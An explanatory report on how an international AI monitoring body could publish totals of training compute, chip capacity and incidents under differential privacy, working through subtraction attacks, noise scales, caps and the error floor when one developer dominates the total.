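# Differential privacy for publishing statistics from international AI monitoring

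## What would be published, and what does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that any given published result is almost as likely with one contributor's record in the data as without it. An organisation that holds confidential records meets this guarantee by adding enough random noise to its statistics before publishing them. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, which covered more than 300 million people.

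An international organisation that monitored AI development would have the same task but only a handful of contributors. It would hold confidential figures from competing companies and states, and outsiders would expect it to publish statistics. No such body exists, though researchers have drafted proposals for several.

### What a monitoring body would collect

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Under the draft, states would report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began. A training run is one continuous effort to train a model, and FLOP (floating-point operations) count the arithmetic it takes. The report would include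 the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. States would also keep a register of every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and states would update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, still presents the text as an example.

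That treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a level that between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. Other designs would allow the largest training runs but record them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, suggests that data centres report how customers use them and that an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, monitor the national regulators. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check for the notice before granting access. The brief also lists the number of AI chips in use and their energy consumption among the things inspectors could verify.

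Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a finer record, a registry in which each data centre would log what its chips did. The data centre would use it to show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking the uses a state declares and looking for uses it has not declared. Incidents are another kind of data. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy summary of a paper led by Noam Kolt, proposes that developers report safety-critical information, and that some damaging reports circulate without the developer's name. With about ten developers in the world, a remark about the model's size could be enough to identify its maker even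 if the name is left out.

The case for publishing anything from these records is less developed than the case for collecting them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives the clearest reason to publish. It hopes that verification could build a "common, trusted source of information about AI capacities and trajectories" and so lower the risk of an arms race. The treaty draft suggests a second reason. Its technical body would pass information on declared training runs to the United States and China, whose representatives would sit on the governing council, but most other members would depend on whatever the body published. Those members would probably want at least the world's total training computation, the total stock of chips and the number of serious incidents.

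Even publishing totals worries the people who would supply the data. The board warns that basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other, strategically sensitive information. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study.

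Nobody appears to have proposed differential privacy for the statistics of an international AI monitoring body. The nearest work is *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which lists it among the tools for letting outsiders examine AI systems. The paper separately suggests that companies could pool information about accidents without revealing which company supplied it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) also lists differential privacy, as one component of software for outside researchers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends privacy-preserving technologies in more general terms for overseeing computing power. Publishing a total that covers ten rivals is a different task from any of these.

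### How a total gives away its parts

In an invented example, there are ten frontier developers, meaning companies or state projects that train models near the largest scale of their time. Their training computation over one year, in units of 10^26 FLOP, is 40, 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1. The monitoring body publishes only the total, 100.

The developer with 20 subtracts its own figure from the total and learns that its nine rivals used 80 between them. Suppose it also estimates, from the models they release and the data centres they rent, that the eight smaller rivals used 40 between them, give or take 4. The largest developer, whose figure matters most, must then have used between 36 and 44.

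Finer tables make the subtraction exact. If the developers with 12 and 8 are the only two in their region, and the body publishes a regional total of 20, each can work out the other's exact figure. Revisions can also reveal a figure exactly. Suppose the developer with 8 files late, so the body publishes a total of 92 in March and revises it to 100 in June. Anyone who kept the March edition can subtract one total from the other to get the late filer's figure.

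A publisher can try to block each of these attacks that it thinks of, by merging regions or refusing to revise published statistics. These defences depend on a guess about what the attacker already knows, and the attacker here may be a state with an intelligence service. Differential privacy doesn't need this guess, because its limit on what a release adds to an observer's knowledge holds even if the observer already knows every record except one.

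### The definition

The definition starts from two neighbouring datasets, which differ only in what the guarantee must hide. In the example, one dataset holds all ten developers and its neighbour holds nine of them. A mechanism, written M, is any random procedure that turns a dataset into something publishable. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter epsilon (ε) if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible results,

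Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

Since D₁ and D₂ are interchangeable, the inequality holds in both directions. At epsilon 0, the two probabilities are equal and the publication carries no information. They differ by a factor of at most 1.11 at epsilon 0.1, and at most 2.72 at epsilon 1. A smaller epsilon gives more protection but requires more noise.

An exact total fails the test at any epsilon. The total is 100 with all ten developers in the data and 60 without the largest one, so the result "100" has probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and no finite factor multiplied by 0 gives 1. Because the test compares the probabilities of results, differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a number, so a reader cannot tell whether a "97" in a table is private just by looking at it.

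*Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025), a study of American business statistics, gives a more general form of the inequality. It replaces ε with a distance between the two datasets, which the publisher may define. Setting this distance to ε times the number of records on which the datasets differ gives the original definition. In that definition, neighbouring datasets differ in the value of one record, whereas in the version above, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Both versions require the same noise for a total in which each figure lies between zero and a fixed upper limit.

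### How much noise, and of what shape

The amount of noise depends on the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most that one unit can change it. The sensitivity Δ is the largest value of |f(D₁) − f(D₂)| over all neighbouring datasets, where f is the exact statistic. For example, adding or removing one developer changes the number of developers that had a serious incident during the year by at most 1, so Δ = 1. A total of training computation has no such natural limit, so the body has to cap how much one developer can contribute and reduce larger figures to the cap. The sensitivity then equals the cap. The body cannot use the largest figure in its files as the cap, because a noise level based on confidential data would reveal information about that data.

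The standard way to publish a single number with differential privacy is the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The probability density of publishing x when the true value is f(D) is proportional to exp(−|x − f(D)|/b). Moving from D₁ to D₂ shifts the true value by at most Δ, so the density at any x changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ/b) = e^ε, as ε-differential privacy requires.

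Suppose that three of the ten developers had an incident, and that the body chooses epsilon 1. The noise then has scale 1, and the chance that it exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t). Noise beyond 3 occurs about 5% of the time, so the published count would lie between 0 and 6 in about nineteen years out of twenty. The same mechanism would produce the same error of about 3 in a city's count of 30,000 households, where it would be negligible. The noise depends on how much one unit can change the count, so it does not shrink with the population.

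The other common choice is Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It does not meet the inequality above for any epsilon, because the tails of a bell curve fall so steeply that the ratio of the two probabilities exceeds any bound for results far enough out. Publishers who use it accept a slightly weaker promise. One version adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, which allows for very unlikely results where the ratio exceeds the bound.

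Webb and colleagues prefer a measure based on how well an observer could use a statistical test to tell which of two neighbouring datasets lies behind the published figure. With μ = Δ/σ, this is as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. An observer who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can detect a developer's presence at most 26% of the time at μ = 1, and at most 91% of the time at μ = 3. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), the variant that the Census Bureau adopted, describes the same noise with a parameter rho, equal to μ²/2.

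### Epsilon as odds

Epsilon has no unit, and "epsilon 4" means little to a diplomat, but it can be converted into a limit on how much a published figure can change an observer's odds. Suppose an observer knows nine of the ten records and wonders whether the tenth developer is in the data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the published figure multiplies the observer's odds that the developer is in the data by the probability of that figure if the developer is in, divided by its probability if the developer is out. Differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε. An observer who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, can therefore reach odds of at most e^ε to 1.

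| Epsilon | Odds grow at most by a factor of | Starting from 50%, at most | Starting from 10%, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 15% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98% | 86% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

These figures are upper limits, and an observer who sees an ordinary result will often learn less. But at epsilon 10 the guarantee rules out almost nothing, because it allows an observer to go from 50% confidence to near certainty. A publisher might still have reasons to choose 10, for instance because known attacks need more precision than the noisy statistics allow. Those reasons would have to come from evidence about attacks rather than the mathematical guarantee.

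The calculation treats a developer's presence in the data as the secret, but presence is rarely secret for large companies because the leading developers are well known. The same bound applies to guessing whether a developer's capped figure is high or low, since noise that can hide a whole contribution can also hide a change in it.

### Several publications, several units, later processing

A monitoring body would publish multiple statistics over time, and the privacy losses from releases based on the same data add up. This rule is called composition. For example, two releases at epsilon 1 together satisfy epsilon 2. The 90-day register in the treaty draft would allow four editions a year. At epsilon 0.5 each, a developer that appears in every edition would have a total epsilon of 2 after one year and 10 after five, which is the bottom row of the table. The body could instead fix the total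 epsilon in advance and divide it among the releases, but this would make each figure noisier.

Privacy loss accumulates more slowly with Gaussian noise, because the squares of μ add rather than μ itself. Twenty releases at μ = 0.5 give a total μ of about 2.2, instead of the 10 that simple addition would give. Even so, the observer with the 5% false-alarm rate can catch the developer at most 72% of the time after twenty releases, up from at most 13% after one.

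The total privacy loss is harder to work out when other organizations publish from the same data. Webb and colleagues took up their subject partly because of such a case in the United States, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. Its data have 54 separate owners (the states, the District of Columbia, two territories and the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics), and each may publish tables from its own part. The current method withholds risky figures and prints the rest exactly, so someone could combine a federal table with one state's table and undo the protection of another state's data. When every release carries its own noise, the combined privacy loss stays finite and the owners can calculate it. A treaty member could still publish an exact national total for its own developers. The monitoring body's noise cannot undo that disclosure, but it limits how much more the body's own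 figures reveal.

Privacy loss adds up across developers as it does across publications. If the guarantee covers one developer at epsilon 1, it covers a group of k developers at epsilon k, because removing them one at a time takes k steps, and each step can change the probability of any published result by a factor of up to e. This property, called group privacy, matters for states because a statistic that protects each company fairly well can protect its government very little. If a state has four developers on its territory, its whole programme is covered only at epsilon 4, and an observer who was 50% sure of something about the programme could become 98% sure.

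The last basic property is that nothing anyone does to a differentially private result can weaken the guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the confidential data. Any conclusion an observer draws from the published figure corresponds to a set of possible figures that would lead to it, and the inequality already covers every such set. The body may therefore round a noisy count, replace −1 incidents with 0 or adjust regional figures until they sum to the world total. An attacker cannot weaken the guarantee with a faster computer or a cleverer algorithm either. New information from elsewhere can still change the attacker's beliefs, but the published figure's contribution to that change stays within a factor of e^ε.

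### What the guarantee leaves unprotected

Differential privacy in this form protects the published statistics, but not the exact figures that somebody must first collect, store and add up. A spy could still copy those figures from the register. Bluemke and colleagues distinguish input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means that a party can process information without being able to read it, and the tools for it come mostly from cryptography. Output privacy means that the recipient of a result cannot work back to the data behind it, and differential privacy is the chief tool for this. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a design for sharing AI computation across many machines, likewise states that differential privacy can protect a released statistic but does not by itself hide an ordinary unencrypted request from the machine that processes it.

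Proposals for AI verification mostly address protecting the data that goes into a computation. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre that rival states would jointly verify and that would run privacy-preserving computations. A Lawfare article outlines the principle for a treaty between the United States and China: one side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result and can be certain it is genuine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes hardware that already does some of this, but doubts that it would withstand every attack a state could mount.

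Suppose that it did withstand them. Ten developers feed encrypted figures into the shared computation, nobody sees the 40 or the 20, and the output is 100. The developer with 20 can still subtract its own figure from that total. Even perfect secrecy during the computation doesn't stop the result from revealing its inputs. Adding noise to the result limits what it reveals but can't protect data that leaked earlier, so a monitoring body whose members distrust one another would probably need both protections, with the noise added inside the protected computation. Developers could instead add noise to their own figures before reporting them, so that no central office ever held the exact values. For the same level of protection, this would make the statistics much less accurate. It would also defeat the purpose of the body, whose inspectors need exact figures to judge whether a training run stayed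 below a legal limit.

The guarantee also does not cover conclusions that an observer could reach without the developer's data. In the standard example, a study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premium of a smoker who never took part. The finding harms the smoker even though the study did not use the smoker's record. Similarly, an observer can learn about a developer from its visible infrastructure. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents to be hard to hide because of their size and power consumption. Adding noise to a published total does not conceal a data centre that is visible in satellite images.

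Inference from rivals works similarly. If nine developers doubled their training computation in a year, an analyst will suspect that the tenth did too, whether or not the tenth filed a return. The ceilings in the table of odds are calculated on the assumption that the developer's presence or figure tells the observer nothing about the other nine. That assumption is doubtful among companies that watch one another and buy chips from the same few suppliers, so an observer's odds can change in total by more than a factor of e^ε. Differential privacy limits only the part of the change that depends on the developer's own record.

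## How many developers and training runs would the data cover?

The noise added to a count is about the same size however many developers or training runs the data cover, so the monitoring body's counts would be more useful if they covered more of them. That number depends on who has to report, which laws and proposals usually decide by setting a threshold of training compute, the computation used to train a model.

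### Counts above fixed thresholds

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level and could not rule out another 22. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate was speculative, with a range that started at 5 × 10^25.

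That list is more than a year old, so forecasts are probably a better guide to the present number. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) started from 296 models released between 2017 and 2023. They projected that the world's AI computation would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a compromise between the 6.3-fold growth in past data and another researcher's forecast of 3.4-fold growth. They assumed that 40% of this computation would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They gave each year's largest run a random share of this training compute, mostly between 5% and 50%. Following the pattern of past years, they divided the compute among size classes so that each class got about ten times as much as the class of models a tenth of the size. Then they drew models at random until they had used up each class's share, and repeated the simulation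 1,000 times.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | Within a factor of 10 of the largest, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Each cell gives the median forecast, with the 90% interval in brackets. The number of models above each fixed threshold grows faster than linearly. For example, the median for 10^25 FLOP rises by 22 models in 2025 and by 48 in 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030.

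Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every observed count fell inside their 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. They also note that their database leaves out many less prominent models, so their median estimates are probably too low, especially for models far below the frontier.

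The 10^26 threshold in their forecast comes from the US AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of some advanced models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before companies would have had to start complying, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

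Commerce had also tried to collect data similar to the monitoring body's. In September 2024 it proposed that developers and computing providers report on the development, training and testing of powerful models, as described in Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024). Every quarter, companies would have notified the government of training runs and computing clusters above set sizes, or confirmed that they had nothing to report. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The proposal was based on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

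The number of runs also depends on what counts as one run. Epoch AI treats the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) says developers should count everything they spend on a project, including abandoned versions and any "teacher" model whose outputs help train the final one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving abandoned versions out. The monitoring body would have to choose a rule before collecting data, since two developers following different rules could report very different figures for the same work.

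### Thresholds that follow the largest model

A threshold can also be set relative to the largest model so far. For example, a developer might have to report any model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute. Kumar and Manning find that such thresholds capture a fairly stable number of new models each year. Their medians are about 7 models within a factor of 3 of the largest, 15 within a factor of 10, and 21 to 22 within a factor of 30. The intervals are wide. For 2028, they are 3 to 17, 7 to 35 and 11 to 55, respectively.

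The count is stable largely because they draw the largest run's share of training compute from the same range every year. Growth in total compute therefore makes all the large runs bigger without changing how many are close to the largest. The count depends on how concentrated the industry is. They point out that if the largest run takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, whereas if it takes 5%, up to 20 can. Epoch AI projects a lower count. It finds a historical median of 3 models a year with more than 10% of the largest run's compute, and extrapolates the trend to 11 in 2030.

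The threshold therefore determines whether the population stays small. If the guarantee covers one training run at a time, an error of 3 at epsilon 1 is about 2% of a count of 165 models, 20% of a count of 15, and 100% of a count of 3.

A low fixed threshold helps much less with totals of compute. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, models within a factor of 10 of the largest used 90% of the training compute. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 37% by itself. Models in the next size class down used less than 9%. A threshold ten times lower would have covered many more runs, but Gemini Ultra would still have made up more than a third of the total.

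A moving threshold can also leak confidential information. If the threshold is known to be a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the body announces that this year's threshold is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, anyone can work out that the largest run used 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The body could avoid this by setting the threshold from public estimates instead of its confidential files.

### How concentrated is AI compute?

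Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the most recent comparison of developers, estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers were using in December 2025. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
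|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate of training compute for 25 of the 33 models on its list. xAI (now SpaceXAI) had the least capacity of the five developers at the end of 2025, but it accounts for 39% of the total training compute, almost entirely because of Grok-3. The total mixes models from several years and leaves out some that may have been very large, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, it suggests that a single run can dominate total training compute even when several developers have similar numbers of chips.

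The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of all the shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized contributors that would be just as concentrated. In the ten-developer example, the index is 0.40² + 0.20² + … + 0.01² = 0.229, equivalent to about 4.4 equal developers. The equivalent number is 4.5 for the five developers' capacity and 4.3 for the training compute of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, so the invented example is about as concentrated as the real estimates. But the index doesn't show the size of the largest share, which matters here because the noise on a total has to be large enough to hide the largest contribution. The largest developer has 40% of the total in the example and 39% of the training compute, but only 28% of the five developers' capacity.

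The contributors also change if the body collects data from chip owners instead of the developers that use the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so they would barely appear in a register of owners.

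The concentration is even greater among states. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows the two countries accounting for nearly all of the estimated training compute. Either government could therefore estimate the other's training compute by subtracting its own from an exact world total.

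### What outsiders already know

Public estimates of training compute vary in quality. Some developers publish enough to calculate it, as Meta did by reporting Llama 3.1's size and the amount of training data. For others, Epoch AI infers compute from scores on standard tests. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's wider database sorts estimates by confidence, with error margins of a factor of 3, 10 or 30.

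Outsiders have better information about the total number of chips. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Satellite images and building permits help outsiders estimate the capacity of individual sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covers 13 large American data centres with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of all those delivered worldwide at the time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, visible cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using such images to verify future AI agreements, in which case inspectors and the public would share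 some of the same evidence.

Smuggled chips remain hard to track. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total.

### How public knowledge changes the problem

Analysts already break published totals into their parts. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using outside analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the companies' own spending. Analysts would do the same with a monitoring body's totals.

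Suppose the body had published the exact combined capacity of the five developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI could subtract its own capacity and the public estimates for Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI to estimate Google DeepMind's. The existing estimate for DeepMind had a margin of error of about 770,000 H100-equivalents either way. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical, combining the two estimates would reduce the margin to about 510,000. If OpenAI knew its other three rivals' capacity to within 10%, the margin would fall to about 160,000, or a tenth of DeepMind's capacity. The same total would therefore reveal much more to an observer who knew more about the other developers, even if the observer learned it years later.

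The errors may not be independent, either. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the estimates for different companies share an uncertainty about the total number of chips. An exact total would reduce that uncertainty and so could improve the estimates for every company.

Some of the information that the noise would protect is also already public. SpaceXAI's capacity is publicly known to within about 14%, but under a standard guarantee the body would still have to add enough noise to hide the company's whole contribution. A guarantee designed to hide only the gap between the public estimate and the true figure would need less noise. That gap is much wider for DeepMind, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

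Outsiders also can't tell much about how a developer uses its chips from how many it has. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development and serving its users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Satellite images can't show this division. Test scores are also a poor guide to the training compute of models such as o1 and o3, which use extra computation when they answer. A total of chips would therefore need less protection than a total of training compute. A secret state project would need the most protection, because outsiders might not know it existed, and even including it in a count could reveal it.

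## How much noise does a total need when one developer dominates it?

In the ten-developer example, the invented figures for yearly training compute are 40, 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1, in units of 10^26 FLOP, which add up to 100. In this example, the monitoring body publishes only the total, and the privacy guarantee covers one developer at a time.

The body first sets a cap of 50 per developer. None of the ten developers exceeds it, so the total stays at 100. Adding or removing one developer can change this total by at most 50, so at epsilon 1 the Laplace noise has scale 50. About 95% of the time, Laplace noise falls within three times its scale, which would put the published figure between −50 and 250. The figure would be negative about 7% of the time.

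Readers of such a series could miss even a doubling. If every developer doubled its compute, the largest would reach 80, and the body would need a cap of perhaps 100 to avoid reducing that figure. With that cap and fresh noise at epsilon 1 in both years, the second published total would be lower than the first about 28% of the time.

### What a lower cap costs

A cap of 10 reduces the noise scale to 10 and the 95% range to plus or minus 30. It also counts each of the three largest developers as 10, which lowers the total to 58 before noise is added. The published figure would exceed the true total less than 1% of the time. Readers could not correct for the missing 42, because the size of the gap is confidential. The body could fill the gap with a public estimate, but that part of the total would not come from its own records.

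The other way to reduce the noise is to keep the cap at 50 and raise epsilon to 10. The noise scale is then 5 and the 95% range is plus or minus 15, which many readers would accept, but an epsilon of 10 guarantees almost no privacy.

The table shows the mean error for several caps. The mean error is the average distance between the published figure and the true total of 100, and it includes the effects of both the noise and the compute that the cap removes.

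| Cap | Total after capping | 95% noise range at epsilon 1 | Mean error at epsilon 1 | Mean error at epsilon 4 | Mean error at epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 | ±15 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 58 | ±30 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 | 80 | ±60 | 27 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 100 | ±120 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 50 | 100 | ±150 | 50 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | ±300 | 100 | 25 | 10 |

Raising the cap by one unit restores one unit of compute to the total for each developer above it and adds 1/ε to the average size of the noise. The cap is therefore worth raising while more than about 1/ε developers exceed it. *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* (Joseph and Kulesza, 2026) cites a similar result by Amin and colleagues, in which epsilon determines which quantile of the data makes the best cap. At epsilon 1, the rule leaves one developer above the cap, and a cap of 20 gives the smallest mean error, 27. At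 epsilon 0.1, it would leave all ten above the cap, and the body would gain nothing by publishing a total.

The cap of 20 can hide growth at the frontier, and the mean error does not reflect this. If the largest developer doubled its compute from 40 to 80, the capped total would stay at 80. *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (2023) proves more generally that a differentially private estimate with little bias must have a large error. In its experiments on a skewed population, the Laplace mechanism had low bias only when the cap was very large.

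### The largest share sets the error

There is a simple lower limit on the error when the cap leaves the largest developer uncut. Let T be the total, s the largest developer's share and C the cap. The cap must be at least as large as that developer's contribution, so C ≥ sT. The noise has scale C/ε, and the mean absolute value of Laplace noise equals its scale. As a fraction of the total, the mean error is therefore

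C/(εT) ≥ s/ε.

The number of developers matters only because it limits how small the largest share, s, can be. Ten equal developers would each have a 10% share, so the mean error would be at least 10% at epsilon 1. If the largest share were 40%, the body would need epsilon 4 to reduce the mean error to 10% and epsilon 8 to reduce it to 5%, and both values give weak privacy guarantees. If the guarantee covered whole states instead of single developers, the mean error at epsilon 1 would be at least 72%, because the United States has 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022.

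Public estimates can be more accurate than a total with this much noise. Epoch AI estimated that five leading developers had a combined capacity of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Even if its errors for the five companies were all in the same direction, its 90% intervals would put the true total between 4.3 and 8.8 million. A monitoring body that had the exact figures and used a cap of 2 million and an epsilon of 1 would publish a total with a 90% range of plus or minus 4.6 million.

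Larger populations have the same problem if one member is big enough. Webb and colleagues give the example of Disneyland Resort, which employs about 36,000 people in Orange County, California. They conclude that enough noise to hide it would make regional economic statistics meaningless. With a cap of 36,000 jobs and epsilon 1, the mean error would be 36,000 jobs in every table, even for counties with fewer jobs than that.

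### Choosing the cap without looking

Setting the cap at the largest figure in the body's files would break the privacy guarantee. With all ten developers in the data, the cap would be 40, and at epsilon 1 the noise would have scale 40 around a total of 100. Without the largest developer, the cap would be 20, and the noise would have scale 20 around a total of 60. A published figure of 300 would then be about 550 times more likely with the largest developer than without it, but epsilon 1 allows a factor of at most 2.72. The body would also want to tell readers how noisy the total was, and a noise scale of 40 would reveal the largest developer's figure.

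That leaves two options, which *Answering Summation Queries for Numerical Attributes under Differential Privacy* (2019) describes. The body can set the cap without using the confidential data, or it can set the cap from the data with a differentially private procedure, which uses part of the privacy budget.

Joseph and Kulesza point out that prior knowledge is often enough to set a cap for quantities such as human age or height, but a cap for training compute is harder to set. Suppose the best public estimate for the largest developer is 40, and the body allows for a 2.2-fold error, the average for Epoch AI's estimates from test scores. The cap would then be 88, and the mean error at epsilon 1 would be 88% of the total. The body would also have to revise the cap often if the world's AI computation grows about fourfold a year, as Kumar and Manning project.

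A private search for the cap works well only with many records. The usual method uses an estimate of a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, as the cap. In heavy-tailed data, where a few contributors are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles can be very far apart. Joseph and Kulesza find no principled reason to prefer one of them. Their alternative tries increasingly large caps. For a single total, it counts the contributors above each cap and stops when the noisy count falls below a noisy threshold.

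With a rho of 0.1 for the sum, the value in their experiments, the threshold is between four and five contributors. If the search also has a rho of 0.1, the noise on each count averages about 9. They designed the method for populations in which an error of that size hardly matters, but the population in the example is only ten. Their candidate caps start at 1 and rise by 0.1% at a time, so the search would almost certainly stop at a cap below 2, and the capped total would be at most 19.

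*DP-S4S* (Qiu, Xiao and Yang, 2026) describes another approach, called R2T. It calculates a noisy total for every cap that is a power of two, subtracts a margin from each total to make it very probably an underestimate, and publishes the highest result. In the example, the body might try the six caps from 2 to 64 and give each a sixth of the total epsilon of 1. At a cap of 2, the capped total is 19 and the noise already has a scale of 12. A margin that made the result an underestimate 95% of the time would be about 28, so the result would be negative on average. The results for the five higher caps would also be negative on average.

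### Could a better method avoid the error?

All these methods add noise to a capped total. A short argument shows that there is a limit to how accurate any differentially private procedure can be, even one that works differently.

Without the largest developer, the true total falls from 100 to 60. No published number can be less than 20 away from both. Let p be the probability of an error of at least 20, on whichever of the two datasets the method does worse. With all ten developers in the data, the method publishes a figure between 80 and 120 with probability at least 1 − p. Without the largest developer, any figure in that range is wrong by more than 20, so the method publishes one with probability at most p. Differential privacy allows the first probability to be at most e^ε times the second. Therefore

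1 − p ≤ e^ε × p, and so p ≥ 1/(1 + e^ε).

At epsilon 1, any method has at least a 27% chance of being off by 20 or more on at least one of the two datasets. The minimum is 12% at epsilon 2, 1.8% at epsilon 4 and 0.005% at epsilon 10. Gaussian noise satisfies a weaker privacy guarantee, but the minimum is still 31% at μ = 1.

The 27% is closely related to the table of odds, because an observer who starts at 50% can reach at most 73% confidence at epsilon 1, which leaves 27%. If the published total were reliably within 20 of the truth, the observer could tell whether the largest developer was in the data by checking whether the total was above or below 80.

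The argument does allow a method to do well on one dataset at the expense of the other. A body that ignored its records and published "100" every year would reveal nothing. Its figure would be exactly right in the example but wrong by 40 if the largest developer left.
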